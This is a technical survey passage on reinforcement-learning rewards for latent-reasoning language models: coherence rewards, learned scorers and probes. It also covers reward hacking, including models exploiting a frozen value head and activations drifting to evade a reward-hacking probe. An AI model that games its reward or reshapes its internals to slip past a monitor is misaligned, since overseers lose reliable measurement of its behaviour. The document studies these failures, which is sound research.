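Coconut and SIM-CoT do best at three steps, the number they were trained with, and get worse when forced to run longer. ATP-Latent stops by itself, so raising the step limit does not hurt its performance.

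The first column may be more informative about the latent states. ATP-Latent does much worse than Coconut when it has to answer after one step, which suggests that its later latent states contribute more to the answer than Coconut's do. Answering this early is also unusual for the model, so some of the drop may not come from lost reasoning. The coherence reward did not cause this pattern, because the model already showed it before reinforcement learning.

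### Scoring the equations

Once the decoder has turned the latent states into equations, a short program can score them. It collects every number on the left-hand side of any equation, together with the final answer, into a set $\mathcal{S}$. The coherence score is

$$R_{\text{coh}} = \frac{\text{number of equations whose result is in } \mathcal{S}}{\text{number of equations}}$$

For the first solution to the duck problem, the decoder should produce 16 − 3 = 13, 13 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The set contains the numbers on the left-hand sides (16, 3, 13, 4, 9 and 2) and the answer, 18. All three results (13, 9 and 18) are in the set, so the score is 3/3, or 1. The table compares this rollout with three others that a model might produce.

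| Decoded equations | Answer | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 = 13, 13 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 3 = 13, 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | 1/3 |
| 16 − 3 = 12, 12 − 4 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 | 16 | 1 |

The rollout with a score of 1/3 reaches the right answer but never uses the 7 or the 13 that it calculates. Zheng and Lee interpret a mismatch like this as a sign of a poor reasoning policy, or of latent states that don't contribute to the answer. The last rollout gets its first subtraction wrong but uses the wrong number consistently, so it scores 1. The score measures only whether later steps use earlier results, though a program could easily check the arithmetic of each equation too.

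The coherence reward also doesn't check where the numbers come from. A rollout that decodes to the single equation 9 × 2 = 18 and answers 18 scores 1, even though no step shows where the 9 comes from.

Zheng and Lee describe the score as counting results that appear in the following steps or in the answer, but their formula counts a match in any step, including earlier ones. The two versions agree when the equations come in the usual order. They differ if the decoder produces the first solution backwards, as 9 × 2 = 18, 13 − 4 = 9 and 16 − 3 = 13. Under the formula, all three results count and the score is 1. Under the description, only the 18 counts, because the 9 and the 13 are reused only in earlier equations, so the score is 1/3. The formula also counts a result that matches an operand in its own equation, as in 9 × 1 = 9.

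### Combining coherence with a correct answer

ATP-Latent's reward for a rollout is

$$f = (1 + 0.1\,R_{\text{coh}})\,R_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the model writes the marker that should come before its answer. If all four rollouts in the table are formatted correctly, they receive rewards of 1.60, 1.60, 1.53 and 0.50.

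Because the formula multiplies the bonus by correctness, a wrong answer never receives it. If the formula added $0.1\,R_{\text{coh}}$ instead, the rollout that answered 16 would receive 0.60 rather than 0.50. This would matter most on hard problems, where every rollout in a group may be wrong. The bonus would then be the only difference between them, and training would reinforce the most consistent failure. Under ATP-Latent's formula, well-formatted failures all receive 0.50, so a group of them has no effect on training. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* applies the same condition to a different bonus, which rewards the use of latent reasoning.

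Zheng and Lee also tested a version that needs no answer labels during reinforcement learning:

$$f = R_{\text{coh}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Here the four rollouts would earn 1.50, 1.50, 0.83 and 1.50, so the wrong answer of 16 ties for the highest reward and scores higher than a correct answer. This version can work only if consistent steps usually go with right answers. It still depends indirectly on labels, because the supervised stage trained both the model and the decoder on written solutions.

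### How normalisation enlarges a small bonus

The bonus is at most 0.1, while a right answer earns a reward of 1. But GRPO's standard formula divides by the group's standard deviation, so the bonus's effect also depends on how much rewards vary within the group. We can calculate this effect from the published formulas.

Suppose every rollout in a group is correct and well formatted, and rollout $i$ has coherence $c_i$. Its reward is $1.5 + 0.1\,c_i$. Subtracting the group's mean removes the 1.5, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 0.1:

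$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{0.1\,(c_i - \bar{c})}{0.1\;\text{std}(c)} = \frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\text{std}(c)}$$

In such a group, the weight of the bonus cancels out, so a weight of 0.001 would produce practically the same update as a weight of 0.1. The only difference would come from the tiny constant that programs often add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

If four correct rollouts have coherence scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, they earn rewards of 1.60, 1.60, 1.60 and 1.55. The mean is 1.5875 and the standard deviation is about 0.0217, so the advantages are about +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the last. A reward for correctness alone would give the same advantages to three correct answers and one wrong one, so training discourages the less coherent correct answer as strongly as it would discourage a wrong one.

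The bonus has little effect when a group contains both successes and failures. If two rollouts are correct, with coherence scores of 1 and 0.5, and two are wrong, the rewards are 1.60, 1.55, 0.50 and 0.50, and the advantages are about +1.05, +0.95, −1.00 and −1.00. Correctness determines almost all of the update, and coherence only shifts some credit between the two correct rollouts.

In larger groups, a correct rollout can be penalized for lacking coherence even when some other answers are wrong. Suppose a correct rollout with no coherence earns 1.50, one other rollout fails, and all the rest earn 1.60. With more than 12 rollouts, the group's mean rises above 1.50, so the correct but incoherent rollout has a negative advantage.

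The bonus matters more overall when the model already solves more problems reliably. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight rollouts in a group are correct. At 50%, the chance is 0.4%. The bonus therefore has the most influence on easy problems, and its influence grows as training makes more problems easy.

*Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) analyses the same effect in a method that adds small scores, computed from the model's own predictions, to GRPO. It presents the effect as an advantage, since groups that GRPO would waste still contribute to training, and argues that sharpening the model's confidence in valid reasoning is good. This holds only if the extra score tracks good reasoning, which cannot be checked from the answers in a group where all of them are correct.

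Leaving out the division would keep the bonus small. In the formula Ren gives for LSRL, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. Three of the four correct rollouts above would then have an advantage of +0.0125 and the fourth −0.0375, too small to outweigh the advantages from groups in which some answers are wrong. ATP-Latent also sets the weight of GRPO's KL penalty to zero, so the model is not penalised for moving away from the supervised model, even if the coherence score pushes it in a bad direction.

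### What the experiments show

Zheng and Lee tested the model before reinforcement learning, after training on coherence without answer labels, and after training on the combined reward. Both kinds of training included the format reward.

| Reward | GSM8K | GSM8K-hard | MultiArith | SVAMP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 9.3% | 90.0% | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| Coherence only | 40.9% | 9.5% | 90.6% | 46.0% | 46.7% |
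| Correctness and coherence | 42.3% | 9.8% | 94.4% | 44.2% | 47.7% |

The coherence reward alone raised the average by 0.9 points, and more than half of that gain came from SVAMP. The combined reward raised the average by 1.9 points, mostly through gains on MultiArith and GSM8K, but did worse than coherence alone on SVAMP. The same Llama model averaged 54.3% when Zheng and Lee trained it to write out its equations, but it then generated three times as many tokens (25.4 versus 8.4).

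These results show that coherence can replace answer labels to a small extent. They don't show how much it adds when labels are available, because the table has no row for the correctness reward without coherence. The 1.9 points are the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole, and the correctness reward alone might have produced nearly all of them or only about half.

In the only direct comparison, a curve of validation accuracy on GSM8K during training, Zheng and Lee report that accuracy was clearly lower when they removed the coherence bonus. They suggest that the bonus usefully reweights the correct rollouts, which matches the calculation above. The evidence for adding coherence to task success in ATP-Latent therefore comes from one model, tested on one set of problems of the same kind it trained on.

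Zheng and Lee also checked whether coherence correlates with correctness. Before reinforcement learning, they scored the coherence of rollouts on the training problems and normalised the scores within each group. Correct rollouts averaged +0.26 and incorrect ones −0.33, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. If coherence varied in every group, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3, where 1 would mean that coherence predicted correctness perfectly. A signal of that strength can improve a model on average, but when used alone it also rewards many wrong answers. They report that training on coherence alone improved GSM8K accuracy during the first 800 steps.

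Their comparison with other latent-reasoning methods is another reason to doubt that coherence is the main source of the gain. They applied reinforcement learning to Coconut, to a Coconut model trained further with SIM-CoT, and to CoLaR, which compresses several words of reasoning into each latent state. The scores are averages over the same four tests.

| Method | Before reinforcement learning | After | Change |
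|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaR | 42.0% | 41.8% | −0.2 |
| Coconut | 41.7% | 45.5% | +3.8 |
| Coconut with SIM-CoT | 46.0% | 47.1% | +1.1 |
| ATP-Latent | 45.8% | 47.7% | +1.9 |

Coconut gained twice as much as ATP-Latent. Coconut has no decoder to turn its latent states into equations, so a coherence reward cannot explain its gain. It also started four points lower, which left more room for improvement. Zheng and Lee emphasise that ATP-Latent gained more than SIM-CoT, and credit the variational autoencoder, the stop head and the coherence reward together, but the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

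*Beyond Imitation* reports a headline advantage of 4.1 points for ATP-Latent over SIM-CoT, but that SIM-CoT model had no reinforcement learning and averaged 43.6%. ATP-Latent's lead shrinks to 0.6 points against the stronger SIM-CoT model, which was trained with reinforcement learning. All of that lead comes from MultiArith, where ATP-Latent scored 94.4% and SIM-CoT 90.6%. If the test has 180 problems, as these percentages suggest, the difference is seven answers. The two were almost level on GSM8K (42.3% against 42.1%), and SIM-CoT did better on the other two tests.

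Removing other parts of ATP-Latent also made little difference. The average fell by 0.5 points without the variational autoencoder and by 0.8 without the stop head. Ranking the components would require repeated training runs because these gaps are so small.

Reinforcement learning did not narrow the model's range of solutions. Zheng and Lee ran each problem 64 times with noise and found that the model trained with reinforcement learning had a higher pass@k than the supervised one for every $k$ from 1 to 64. When they decoded the latent states, they found a wider variety of valid routes to the same answer. A coherence score should allow this variety, since it does not favour one valid route over another, but the noise and the correctness reward may have contributed just as much.

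### Asking another model to use the decoded steps

Matching numbers between equations is a narrow test of whether reasoning is coherent. A broader test is whether somebody else could follow the decoded steps to the right answer. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this idea in Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), a method described in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*

DLR replaces continuous latent states with a fixed set of codes. Chang and colleagues turn written solutions into images, compress each image into a short series of vectors, and replace each vector with the nearest of 10,000 learned codes. The reasoning model then learns to produce these codes as extra words in its vocabulary. Because the model assigns each code a probability, as it does with words, GRPO needs no added noise or stand-in distribution. A typical grade-school problem takes about six codes.

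During reinforcement learning, a decoder translates the codes into text. A frozen evaluator, such as the model as it was before any latent training, reads the question and the decoded text and gives its own answer. The reward is

$$r = R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda_{\text{proc}}\,R_{\text{proc}} + \lambda_{\text{fmt}}\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ depends on the reasoning model's answer, $R_{\text{proc}}$ on the evaluator's answer and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ on the format. The two $\lambda$ values are weights. DLR adds the process reward instead of multiplying it by correctness, so a rollout can earn it even if the final answer is wrong. Sound reasoning with a mistake at the end therefore gets some credit, whereas ATP-Latent treats it as a complete failure.

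Chang and colleagues ran the comparison that is missing from the ATP-Latent table, using a Qwen model with four billion parameters.

| Training | GSM8K | GSM8K-hard | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 14.7% | 68.7% | 97.8% |
| Correct answer and format | 59.6% | 16.2% | 72.3% | 98.3% |
| Correct answer, format and process reward | 63.3% | 18.3% | 72.7% | 98.3% |

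The process reward added 3.7 points on GSM8K, 2.1 on GSM8K-hard and almost nothing on the two easier tests. The standard deviation across five random seeds was at most 0.4 points for each result, so the gains on the two harder tests are unlikely to be noise. This is the clearest evidence that rewarding the decoded steps as well as the answer can work better than rewarding the answer alone. However, the reward for correct answers and format supplied 11.6 of the 15.3 points that reinforcement learning added on GSM8K. The same Qwen model scored 81.2% after supervised training on written solutions.

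The evaluator sees the question, so it may solve an easy problem without using the decoded steps, a weakness that ATP-Latent's decoder avoids. If the evaluator does this for every rollout in a group, the process reward is the same for all of them and cancels out. The reward therefore affects training mainly on problems where the decoded text changes the evaluator's answer, by helping or misleading it.

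An example from Chang and colleagues shows how much can go undetected by both kinds of test. Eliza earns 10 dollars an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and she works 45 hours. The decoded text calls her Ethan. It contains 40 × 10 = 400 and 5 × 12 = 60, followed by 400 + 60, without showing that the overtime rate is 12. The model still gives the right answer, 460.

ATP-Latent's rule would detect no error, because the last expression uses both results. A capable evaluator could also work out the overtime rate from the question and reach 460. In another example, a runner does three 60-metre sprints, but the decoded text describes 180 miles in one sprint. Chang and colleagues consider wrong names and units minor decoder errors that leave the underlying reasoning intact. That is plausible, but it means the decoded text is not a fully reliable record of what the codes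 represent.

LSRL's grader, GPT-4.1 nano, can grade ordinary prose and could in principle detect a wrong unit or a missing step. ATP-Latent's rule needs equations, and Zheng and Lee leave its extension to natural language for later work. But a grader's scores are less exact than a comparison of numbers. Ren points out that the grader scores a whole paragraph at once, so a short irrelevant passage may barely lower the score.

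### Measuring fit without decoding

Other researchers avoid the decoder and work with the model's probabilities or vectors. *Hierarchical Latent Reasoning for LLM-based Recommendation* (2026) trains a model to predict which item a user will choose next, and measures how much each latent state helps. After latent state $k$, it calculates the log-probability $\ell_k$ that the model gives to the item the user actually chose. The gain from that state is

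$$\Delta_k = \ell_k - \ell_{k-1}$$

where $\ell_0$ is the log-probability with no latent states. Suppose the right item has a probability of 0.10 at first, then 0.20, 0.15 and 0.40 after three latent states. The gains are +0.69, −0.29 and +0.98. The second state made the prediction worse, which a reward for the final prediction alone would not show.

The process reward limits the size of each gain before using it. Without these limits, the gains here would add up to 1.39, which is just the total improvement from 0.10 to 0.40, and the detail about individual states would be lost. This reward comes closer than ATP-Latent's to measuring what each latent state contributes, but it requires a known target and doesn't measure whether the states fit together. Like RLTT, it can also undervalue an essential intermediate result that does not yet make the target more probable.

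Agreement between rollouts can serve as a reward signal without a target or a decoder. In *Silence the Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took the last hidden state of each rollout from models that reason in text. They estimated the centre of each group's vectors, giving less weight to outliers, and rewarded rollouts for being close to it. In one sample of 1,000 rollouts on GSM8K, the correct ones were on average 0.25 from the centre and the incorrect ones 1.03.

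On GSM8K, this reward gave higher accuracy than a rule-based reward that checked the answers. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 61.25% with this reward and 58.41% with the rule-based one, and a model with 4 billion scored 82.34% and 79.87%. The MATH results are harder to interpret. With the rule-based reward, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored well below the 0.6-billion one (42.14% against 55.63%), which suggests a problem with that baseline.

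Zhang and colleagues also rescale the rewards so that the closest rollout in every group gets 1 and the farthest gets 0. Like ATP-Latent's bonus in an all-correct group, this magnifies small differences, so even nearly identical right answers can get rewards as far apart as 0 and 1. The centre is also only where most rollouts agree. In their sample, 913 of the 1,000 rollouts were correct, so the majority was right. On a problem where most rollouts make the same mistake, the centre would lie among the wrong answers and the reward would reinforce them.

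## Can a learned scorer judge latent states directly?

A scorer trained on checked answers is a separate network that learns to predict, from the latent states alone, whether an attempt will succeed. It does not depend on most rollouts being right.

### Training the scorer

Du and colleagues trained their scorer on Huginn, whose random starting state gives each attempt a different latent trajectory. They used 32 latent steps and sampled five attempts at each training problem. For MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks with only 374 training problems, they sampled 50 attempts at each.

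The scorer averages each latent state over the tokens of the written answer, which leaves 32 vectors per attempt. A two-layer transformer reads the 32 vectors in order, and a small output network turns the result into a probability $p$ that the answer is right. Training minimises

$$-\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a prediction of 0.2 costs 1.61. Training took between one and about four hours per dataset on a single GPU. Du and colleagues call the scorer lightweight, but the dimensions they give imply about 600 million parameters, a sixth of Huginn's size.

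They measured the scorer by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct attempt higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test | Subject | Scorer's accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Easy word problems | 96.0% | 0.987 |
| GSM8K | Harder word problems | 82.0% | 0.884 |
| MBPP | Python programming | 79.0% | 0.807 |
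| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 62.3% | 0.671 |

The AUC rose as the scorer received more of the 32 steps, then levelled off. On GSM8K, it was also higher when the scorer read the states at the last ten tokens of the answer (0.863) than at the first ten (0.742). The scorer therefore works better there as a check on Huginn's finished answers than as an early warning.

A high AUC can also be misleading because it compares attempts at different problems. A scorer that only recognised easy problems would rank most right attempts above most wrong ones, but it would be useless for choosing between two attempts at the same problem. This is a concern on SVAMP because, in one experiment with 1,000 test problems, Huginn got 486 right on every attempt and 454 wrong on every attempt. On only 60 problems were some attempts right and others wrong.

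### How right and wrong trajectories differ

Du and colleagues also looked for differences between correct and incorrect attempts that can be detected without a trained scorer. On problems that Huginn solved only some of the time, the latent states of correct attempts tended to converge along similar paths, while those of incorrect attempts were more scattered.

Du and colleagues then compared four measures of the latent states' geometry. Correct attempts had higher entropy (variation was spread more evenly over the main directions), higher anisotropy (the strongest direction accounted for more of the total variation) and higher intrinsic dimension (more coordinates were needed to describe how neighbouring points are arranged). Their effective rank, a count of directions that gives more weight to the weak ones, was lower. The researchers interpret these differences as more information with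 less noise.

However, these measures pool all the problems in a dataset, so some of the difference may come from the problems rather than the reasoning. Answer length could also contribute. For example, the effective rank cannot exceed the number of tokens in the answer, so it tends to be lower for shorter answers.

In a separate test on one-digit arithmetic, Du and colleagues used Huginn's own output layers to see which digits ranked highest for each latent state. For (3 × 2) + 1, the top digit was 6, the result of the multiplication, after 32 steps and 7 after 64. For (8 − 2) + 2, it was 6 after 32 steps and still 6 after 64. If Huginn had answered with its top digit after 32 steps, both attempts would have been marked wrong, and the labels would not have distinguished the half-finished calculation from the stalled one.

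### Choosing among sampled trajectories

Latent Thinking Optimization (LTO), the method Du and colleagues built on this scorer, does not change Huginn's parameters. It samples 20 attempts at a problem, scores them and picks one. To pick, it draws an attempt at random and accepts it with probability

$$\phi_i = \exp\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest score in the set. If it rejects the attempt, it draws again. Suppose three attempts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.37 and 0.02, so LTO ends up with the first attempt 72% of the time, the second 27% and the third 1%.

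With a much smaller $\beta$, LTO almost always picks the highest-scoring candidate, which is called best-of-N sampling. Du and colleagues warn that this works well only if the scorer is nearly perfect, because the highest score may be an error. They prove that LTO's choices follow the distribution that maximises the expected score minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$.

They also prove that if every score is within $\epsilon$ of the truth (1 for a right attempt, 0 for a wrong one), LTO's accuracy is within $\sqrt{4\epsilon/\beta}$ of what a perfect scorer would achieve. This bound is weak, since with $\beta$ at 0.1 it guarantees a gap of at most 20 percentage points only if every score is within 0.001 of the truth. A high AUC does not ensure such accurate scores, because it depends only on their order. A scorer that gave every right attempt 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49 would have a perfect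 AUC and an $\epsilon$ of 0.49.

The experiments are more convincing. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer among the 20 attempts, is the natural comparison because it uses no scorer.

| Test | One attempt | Majority vote of 20 | LTO with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.6% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 26.5% | 26.9% | 30.5% |
| SVAMP | 51.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.0% | 50.4% | 51.7% |
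| MBPP | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.9% |

The SVAMP gain looks small because there was little room for improvement. Selection can help only when the attempts differ. The next table comes from a separate experiment that varied the number of latent steps. The ceiling is the share of problems where at least one of the 20 attempts was right.

| Latent steps | Problems with mixed results | One attempt | LTO | Ceiling |
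|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 136 | 50.3% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| 24 | 86 | 51.5% | 54.9% | 55.4% |
| 32 | 60 | 51.7% | 53.9% | 54.6% |

These figures imply that, at 32 steps, LTO picked a correct attempt on about 53 of the 60 mixed problems, while a single attempt was correct on about 31. The scorer can therefore tell good attempts from bad ones at the same problem, at least on SVAMP, which addresses the earlier concern about easy problems.

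Selection worked best with the fewest steps. On GSM8K, LTO scored 43.4% with 16 steps and 37.8% with 32, although single attempts were about equally accurate with either number of steps. Du and colleagues found that longer trajectories led to less varied answers, which they suggest may be due to overthinking. Scoring a GSM8K attempt takes 0.08 seconds, compared with 39.5 seconds to generate one, but LTO still has to generate all 20 attempts.

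The scorers also transferred between subjects to some extent. A scorer trained on CommonsenseQA improved Huginn's results on all three mathematics sets, and one trained on all the datasets did about as well as the specialised ones. GSM-Symbolic has no training problems, so its four-point gain came from the scorer trained on GSM8K, though the two sets are closely related. Du and colleagues don't claim that the scorer transfers to every task.

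Coconut needs added randomness to produce different attempts for a scorer to choose between. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) used dropout or Gaussian noise for this and trained a scorer called LatentRM. To label each latent step, the researchers completed the attempt many times from that step and recorded the share of correct answers. These labels are more detailed than those of Du and colleagues, who gave each attempt a single mark.

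LatentRM's training compares the candidates at the same step of the same problem:

$$p_t^{(n)} = \frac{\exp(r_t^{(n)})}{\sum_{m}\exp(r_t^{(m)})}$$

Here $r_t^{(n)}$ is the score of candidate $n$ at step $t$, and training raises the $p$ of candidates whose labels are high. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves $p$ unchanged, so giving all candidates higher scores on an easy problem does not help LatentRM in training. Scoring each step separately, with the kind of loss Du and colleagues used, performed poorly. LatentRM consistently improved results, both when used to choose among finished attempts and when used to select which partial attempts to continue.

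### Training the model to raise the score

Özeren and Assenmacher used a scorer to change the model itself, which selection does not do. They call this method Latent RL. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Coconut's curriculum on 300,000 word problems, so that it answered after six latent steps. Latent RL then had two phases.

1. The model answered 20,000 problems from OpenR1-Math-220k, a large mathematics collection. With the model frozen, a linear value head learned to predict from each latent state whether the answer was right.
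2. On 10,000 different problems, training changed the model's parameters to raise the head's predictions for its latent states. The head stayed fixed during each update, since otherwise it could simply have learned to predict success every time. After the update, they refitted it to the actual results.

The second phase does not use a policy gradient. The head is differentiable, so backpropagation can trace its prediction straight back into the latent states, with no need for noise or for a probability at each step. For a linear head with weights $w$ and a bias $b$, followed by the usual logistic function, the prediction and its gradient are

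$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial h} = \rho\,(1-\rho)\,w$$

The gradient's size varies with the prediction, but its direction is always $w$. If $w$ is (2, −1), the head pushes the latent states in the direction (2, −1) for both the egg problem and a geometry problem. A step in that direction can raise the score on every problem, but it is hard to see how the same step could correct a multiplication in one and add a missing case in another.

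In the first phase, the head also had only one trajectory per problem to learn from, because Coconut's latent steps involve no random choice. It could learn which problems the model tended to solve, but it had no examples of a good and a bad trajectory for the same problem. Making a hard problem's latent states resemble those of an easy one would then raise the score without solving the problem.

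Özeren and Assenmacher also ran ordinary GRPO on the same 10,000 problems, leaving the latent steps out of the loss. The first three rows of the table show the latent model, and the last two show the same Qwen model reasoning in words.

| Model | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@4 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, before reinforcement learning | 22.6% | 29.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
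| Latent, GRPO | 21.8% | 24.1% | 9.2% | 14.0% |
| Latent, Latent RL | 22.7% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 13.2% |
| Written, before reinforcement learning | 62.6% | 76.0% | 22.0% | 32.0% |
| Written, GRPO | 72.6% | 82.5% | 38.7% | 50.0% |

Latent RL changed pass@1 by a tenth of a point on each test. GRPO raised the MATH-500 scores slightly but lowered GSM8K pass@4 by almost six points. By contrast, GRPO on written reasoning raised pass@1 by 10.0 points on GSM8K and 16.7 points on MATH-500.

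Özeren and Assenmacher explain the GRPO result by pointing out that the latent model writes no intermediate words for GRPO to reinforce and cannot lengthen its reasoning beyond six steps. The set-up may also have contributed. They gave the latent model a KL penalty with a weight of 0.64, which would have kept it closer to where it started, and gave the written model none. The latent model also solved only 12.4% of MATH-500 problems in four attempts. If the training problems were about as hard, most groups of eight rollouts would have had no right answer to reinforce.

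Latent RL failed in a different way. The value head had a high AUC after the first phase, but in the second phase both its loss and the model's loss fluctuated. Özeren and Assenmacher then froze the head for the whole second phase. The model's loss fell smoothly, which means the predicted reward kept rising, but accuracy did not improve. They think this happened because the frozen head became less accurate as the model changed, and because the model exploited the head's errors instead of reasoning better.

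### Selection compared with optimisation

The two studies suggest an explanation, though neither fully tests it. A scorer learns from latent states that a model produces at one point in its training, and selection only chooses among states of that kind, so the scorer's measured accuracy should roughly hold. Picking one of 20 samples makes any given trajectory at most 20 times more probable, so one that Huginn would produce once in a million attempts would still be picked less than once in 50,000 selections. But selection cannot solve a problem if all 20 attempts are wrong.

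Gradient training has no such limit. Each update moves the latent states towards whatever the scorer rates more highly, and after enough updates they may be unlike anything in the scorer's training data. The scorer still rates them, but no checked answers support those ratings. Refitting the scorer supplies new checked answers, but it also changes the training target each time.

Du and colleagues tested the first half of this explanation, showing that a scorer can improve selection and that the variety of the samples limits the gain. They left reinforcement learning with the scorer to future work. Özeren and Assenmacher tested only optimisation. In their frozen-head run, the score improved but accuracy did not, which matches the second half of the explanation. However, they did not separate the two causes they propose, and a head that had learned only to recognise easy problems could produce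 the same result.

The studies also differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. Du and colleagues used a large scorer that read whole trajectories, including the states behind the written answer, and they had several different attempts per problem. Özeren and Assenmacher used a linear head that read one latent state at a time. A fair test would use the same scorer on the same model, first to select among samples and then as a training target, and check the scorer against real answers throughout.

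### Probes as rewards in 2026

Several studies from 2026 use small networks, often called probes, to score a model's internal vectors for reinforcement learning. The models in these studies write text, so the results show how probes behave during training but not whether they can improve latent steps.

Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, trained a 46-million-parameter scorer on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It reads the last layer's hidden states along with attention maps, which record how strongly each position draws on the others. They trained it on pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same question, and it put the right one first 78.6% of the time for the smaller model and 85.3% for the larger. During GRPO, they add its score $S_i$, relative to the group's average $\bar S$, to the usual advantage:

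$$A_i = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + \beta\,(S_i - \bar{S})$$

They don't divide the score by its standard deviation, so this term isn't magnified the way ATP-Latent's coherence bonus is. They also retrain the scorer periodically on new rollouts. The table shows averages over four mathematics tests.

| Model | Average accuracy, GRPO | With the scorer | Pass@8, GRPO | With the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
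| 1.7B | 33.36% | 34.80% | 52.62% | 55.97% |
| 4B | 45.46% | 45.70% | 61.68% | 65.06% |

The pass@8 gains are larger, but they depend partly on small tests. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each model's gain of 6.67 points there is two problems. With the smaller model, raising the weight $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.5 removed the gain in average accuracy on AIME and AMC. Even so, the results show that adding a score from internal states can improve on a task-success reward alone, if the score's weight is small and the scorer is kept up to date.

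Another safeguard is to freeze the network that the probe reads. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this to reduce false claims by the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They trained probes to imitate the judgements of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search. When a probe flags a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it, and other probes reward good retractions and corrections. During training, these reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. The model being trained can therefore raise its score only by changing what it writes.

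After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, 13 from fixing or retracting individual claims, and only 10 from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. The probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, though Prasad and colleagues caution that this could change with further training.

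This safeguard would be weaker for latent reasoning. A frozen copy can process any text because it was trained on text, but it might not be able to interpret latent states that training had changed, like the fixed decoder in Zhao and colleagues' dialogue system.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides the closest test of selection versus optimisation. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on tasks whose rewards had loopholes, and used a probe on the model's activations to detect when it exploited the loopholes. When they subtracted a penalty from the reward for flagged rollouts, the model's internal vectors drifted in ways that lowered the probe's score, even though the penalty was an ordinary reward and no gradient passed through the probe. Han and colleagues' way of adding a score therefore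 does not by itself rule out such drift.

When Wong and colleagues instead dropped the flagged rollouts from training, the vectors did not drift, but the model still learned to use loopholes that the probe missed. They also found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how useful it was during training. The same may apply to the AUC figures for latent scorers.

A probe can also help without supplying the reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses one to predict a model's expected reward on a problem, then subtracts that prediction from the actual reward as a baseline. The prediction for each rollout comes from the internal states of a different rollout, so changes to a rollout's internal states cannot improve its own advantage. Errors in the probe make training noisier, but the checked answer still determines what training reinforces.

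## Can these rewards be earned without better reasoning?

Reward hacking means raising a reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. A latent-reasoning model could do this by answering correctly without using its latent states. It could also produce latent states that score well with a decoder or classifier but have no effect on the answer. Neither a task-success reward nor a coherence reward measures whether the answer depends on the latent states. To find that out, researchers have to change the states and see whether the answer changes.

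### Right answers from idle latent states

A latent-reasoning model usually still has access to the question when it generates its answer, so it can learn to answer directly from the question without using its latent states. If it has been trained on enough problems like the egg problem, it may answer 31 whatever its six latent states contain. It then receives the full reward, and GRPO reinforces the whole rollout. This shortcut may fail on less familiar problems, and the latent states don't show how the model reached its answer.

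In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a model trained with Coconut's curriculum picks up shortcuts. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice academic questions from MMLU, altered so that option C was right about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on the original data.

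In another experiment, they used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They paired each training question with a passage that hinted at the answer without stating it. The trained model scored nearly 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% without a passage and almost 0% when the passage pointed to a wrong answer.

These experiments did not include a model trained on the same altered data with written reasoning throughout, so they show that latent steps don't prevent shortcuts, but not that latent steps cause them. On HotpotQA, errors caused by the misleading passages rose from 20% to nearly 100% in the second round of training, when latent states first replaced written steps, but by then the model had also seen the altered data twice. The experiments used supervised training, but a task-success reward creates the same incentive to use shortcuts, because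 a shortcut that works on the training problems earns the full reward.

### Coherent equations that are false

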